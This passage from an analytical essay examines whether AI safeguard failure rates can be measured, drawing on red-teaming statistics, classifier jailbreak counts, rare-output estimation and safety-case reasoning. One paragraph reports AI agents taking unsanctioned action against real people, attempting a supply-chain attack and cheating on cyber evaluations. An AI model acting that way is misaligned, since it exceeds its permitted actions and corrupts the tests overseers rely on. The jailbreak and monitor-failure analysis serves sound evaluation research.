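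Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives figures that look more like a failure rate. AISI evaluated 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. It found that every model was vulnerable and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about one harmful behaviour for every 29 attempts, but the average covers models and tasks that may have had very different rates.

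Anthropic has published more detailed counts for its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked red-teamers to find an approach that would extract detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called an approach a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, each at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

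| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads answers together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

These rates are between 0.9 and 1.9 per 100,000 queries, well below 10⁻⁴. But most of the queries came from people who were still searching for a vulnerability. Once someone has found one, later queries that use it may almost always succeed. The rates therefore measure how many queries it takes to find a vulnerability, and a group that sent 114,000 queries to the third system would find one on average.

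The counts are also too small to rank the systems with much confidence. The second system's rate was about half the first's, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time.

The skill of the red-teamers matters too. Nobody in the paid programme found a way to get all eight questions answered about as fully as an unprotected model would answer them. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though with substantial effort.

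Anthropic's final system combined several of these ideas, and red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks are found at a constant rate per hour of effort, the 3/T bound puts that rate below one in about 570 hours. A group that spent 100 hours could then have up to a 16 per cent chance of finding one. This is slightly too high for the SIL 1 band, whose upper limit is one failure in ten demands. The estimate also assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers.

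Even the number of red-teaming hours can be known far less precisely than an airline's flight hours. For an earlier test, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates 4,720 hours of red-teaming, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The classifiers in the earlier test would also have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A safeguard that refused everything would never let a dangerous answer through, so a failure rate means little without the false alarm rate. The 2026 system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, which makes its 1,700 hours of testing more relevant to a product that people would use.

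### Estimating rare answers from small samples

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a question 9,999 times and answer it once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models that anyone can download. For each question, they first generated one answer using the most likely word at every step, then generated 10,000 answers with words chosen partly at random. The table shows how many questions produced at least one harmful answer.

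| Model | Single likeliest answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that asks each question once can miss most of the questions on which a model sometimes fails. Asking every question 10,000 times would find more of them but is expensive, and asking 500 times would give only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

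Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They drew answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0) × (its probability in the original model ÷ its probability in the altered one)

For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 10⁻⁴. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

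Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a question. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the questions without trying to evade refusal, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one question, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Levy and Perl cite evidence that minor changes in wording make leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A developer therefore can't measure the failure probability for "a request about X" without specifying a population of wordings.

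Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst result in a large population of questions from a small sample. They found that the highest probability of a harmful answer among n questions, p(n), roughly follows a power law in its exponent:

−log₁₀ p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The predicted probability is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could expect failures after release even if every question in its own test looked safe.

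Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about ten chemical and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a large error, but each SIL band spans a factor of ten, so forecasts like these might place a model in roughly the right band.

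Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful text, because a computer can calculate that directly. A smaller trial with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. However, Jones and colleagues assumed that questions after release would come from the same population as those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. Their method makes the 3/T bound's assumptions easier to satisfy but does not remove them.

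Both methods also need a grader to decide which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used as graders make mistakes. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In 30,000 answers, the grader would flag about 30 harmless ones and three harmful ones. People could easily check those 33, but to find harmful answers the grader had missed, they would have to read the other 29,967.

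Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the models' weights, so an outside auditor could not use it without the developer's help. They tested it only on single questions to models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. An AI agent that works for hours and reacts to what it finds would be much harder to assess this way.

### Layers that fail together

A developer could try to reach 10⁻⁴ by combining weaker safeguards. If a model's refusal training and a separate classifier each miss one dangerous request in 100, and their misses are independent, only one request in 10,000 will get past both. To support the one-in-100 figure, testers would need only 300 attempts on each safeguard without a miss. But if even 10 per cent of the misses have a shared cause, about one request in 900 will get past both.

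The layers can easily fail for the same reasons. A developer may train them on the same examples or build them from related models, and then both may miss the same kinds of request. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies here, with the added difficulty that attackers can choose which requests to send. Suppose each layer independently misses half of an unusual group of requests and few of the others. If these requests make up one in 1,000 of the test set, they add only 2.5 in 10,000 to the combined failure rate, but attackers who send only these requests get past both layers a quarter of the time.

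Some layered designs provide no redundancy. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a cheap classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a more accurate one, which decided what to block. A dangerous exchange gets through if either classifier misses it. With a 1 per cent miss rate at each stage, the total would be about 2 per cent, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if both had to miss independently. The arrangement saves money, and to limit the loss of protection, Anthropic set the first stage to flag nearly all known attacks.

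The two classifiers also came from the same standard training process. In the final system, Anthropic paired a classifier that reads the model's internal activity with one that reads the text, and found that they detected partly different signals. This gives more reason to expect fewer shared misses than adding another classifier of the same type would, but it does not show that the misses are independent.

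A fault in the test set-up can affect the results for every layer at once. If the testers' software wrongly marks some harmful answers as safe, both layers will look better than they are, and multiplying their measured rates will compound the error. The test environment's isolation can also fail. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and a follow-up examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack through the software supply chain. AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so testers cannot rely on a score without examining how the model got it.

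### Putting a probability on an argument

If tests alone cannot establish the rate, a developer can combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident anyone could be in such an argument. It uses part of a published safety case for cyber misuse, which includes the claim that detecting a new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the system offline would take at most seven days.

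They compared two ways to combine the parts of an argument when every part has to be true:

product rule: confidence = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ)

In their illustration, three claims have probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Even if every other part of the argument is certain, confidence in the argument is 43 per cent under the product rule and at least 30 per cent under the sum of doubts. For 95 per cent confidence in a fragment with seven parts, each part needs about 99.3 per cent.

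Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independent claims, but only the product rule does. The sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on overall confidence however the claims depend on each other, so it is the safer choice here. But under this rule, a full safety case with 100 necessary parts would need 99.95 per cent confidence in each part to guarantee 95 per cent overall.

Confidence in an argument about a safeguard's failure probability is different from the probability itself. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to how often a forecaster is right when predicting sun, such as 19 times in 20. If a developer is 95 per cent confident that its safeguard fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, most of the overall chance of failure may come from the 5 per cent chance that this claim is wrong, as in the conservative Bayesian calculations for software.

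Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities of the individual claims with a version of the Delphi method that uses language models as the experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Using language models would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but they could still be inaccurate, and similar models may agree because they share the same mistakes.

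They also describe a circular problem with monitoring. Developers cannot test a model for types of attack that nobody has imagined, so the safety case relies on detecting such attacks after release. But nobody can be sure that a monitor will detect them, and the remaining risk is just as hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack that the monitor missed.

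They doubt that developers can reach very high confidence for the most serious harms, but think that trying to do so improves the argument, especially when outsiders search for flaws. Separate arguments for the same claim could also raise confidence, because not all of them would have to be right.

### The claim that verification is intractable

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that verifying the safety of a capable AI system is computationally intractable at any tolerance society would accept. One of its theorems is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. For such problems, a single counterexample proves the answer is no, but nobody knows a method that can always confirm a yes quickly.

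The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe only if the formula is true in every case. This shows that some systems are very hard to check, but not that a particular classifier is. The theorem also relies on Yao's assumption that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input can cause a catastrophe. That is a much stricter requirement than a probability band, which only limits how often failures occur.

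Yao extends the result to tolerances above zero, but only those smaller than the lowest non-zero error rate the system could have. Any system that meets such a tolerance makes no errors, so the theorem covers the same case as before. If the input is m binary digits and all combinations are equally likely, the lowest non-zero rate is 2⁻ᵐ. For 1,000 digits, or about 125 characters of text, that is roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The theorem therefore does not apply to a target of 10⁻⁴ for any realistic request.

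Yao nevertheless writes that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The formula implies the opposite, because the region shrinks as the input grows. In this example, 10⁻⁹ is in the region only if the input has fewer than 30 digits.

The argument for requiring 10⁻⁹ also changes the unit from failures per hour to failures per decision. Yao imagines an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically in one of every billion, which would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. That is about 0.0036 failures per hour, 3.6 million times the aviation limit. The argument also treats every error as a catastrophe, whereas most wrong answers from a chatbot do little harm.

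Yao's argument about the worst case is stronger. For any finite set of tests, some system passes all of them and fails on an untested input. This is compatible with the 3/T bound, which limits how common such inputs are under random sampling but does not rule them out. A bad input that almost never occurs may be tolerable in ordinary use. Its rarity offers less protection if attackers or a capable model are searching for it, and Yao is right that average performance is then a poor guide.

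Yao also accepts that developers could rely on testing and monitoring instead of a proof, though the paper calls this "blind risk". Engineers already rely on statistical evidence for modest targets, such as the one at Sizewell B. The practical objection to a 10⁻⁴ target for AI safeguards is that nobody can sample future attackers at random, which would be true even if every computational problem were easy.

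### Where measurement is feasible

Coarser targets are more likely to be measurable. The table counts whole campaigns of 100 hours each and assumes that the testers are as skilled as the attackers.

| Failures allowed per campaign | Clean campaigns needed | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

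Anthropic's red-teaming programmes were already about large enough for the first row. The second row would take six times as many hours as the larger programme, which is expensive but possible for a company that spends billions on computing. A regulator could therefore ask for evidence of a failure probability of one in ten or one in 100, provided it also specified the attackers' skill, time and tools.

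A limited release could make these coarser targets sufficient. In the illustrative allocation, 100 groups a year made a serious attempt. If a developer offered its most dangerous capabilities only to vetted customers, and this cut the number of attempts to one a year, the safeguard could fail once in 100 attempts and still meet the same overall limit. The developer would also have about three and a half days, instead of 53 minutes, to repair a weakness that works for everyone. These gains depend on the vetting, which has its own failure rate.

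Developers also have unusually good records of exposure. Short had to guess how many hours most railway equipment had run, but an AI company can log every request. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, which would make them more representative. They also suggest updating the forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. This would work best for accidental failures and common kinds of misuse, where next month's requests resemble last month's.

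However, the failures are not labelled in the logs. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the safeguard misses one in 100 of those, reviewers who read traffic at random would find about one miss in every 10 million exchanges. The developer could instead plant known dangerous requests in live traffic, as airport authorities send inspectors through security with fake weapons. This would test the safeguard in the product customers use, and might reveal a faulty connection that would not show up in a separate test environment.

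Outsiders can report weaknesses that do not appear in logs or planned tests. In 2025 AISI and its partners at OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in biosecurity safeguards, including new universal jailbreaks, and AISI says it helped to fix critical ones. Such reports do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many weaknesses remain. But if companies recorded when each weakness appeared, was found and was fixed, a regulator could at least measure how long safeguards stay vulnerable to a known attack.

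These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once anyone can download it, the developer cannot log requests, vet users or withdraw a faulty version.
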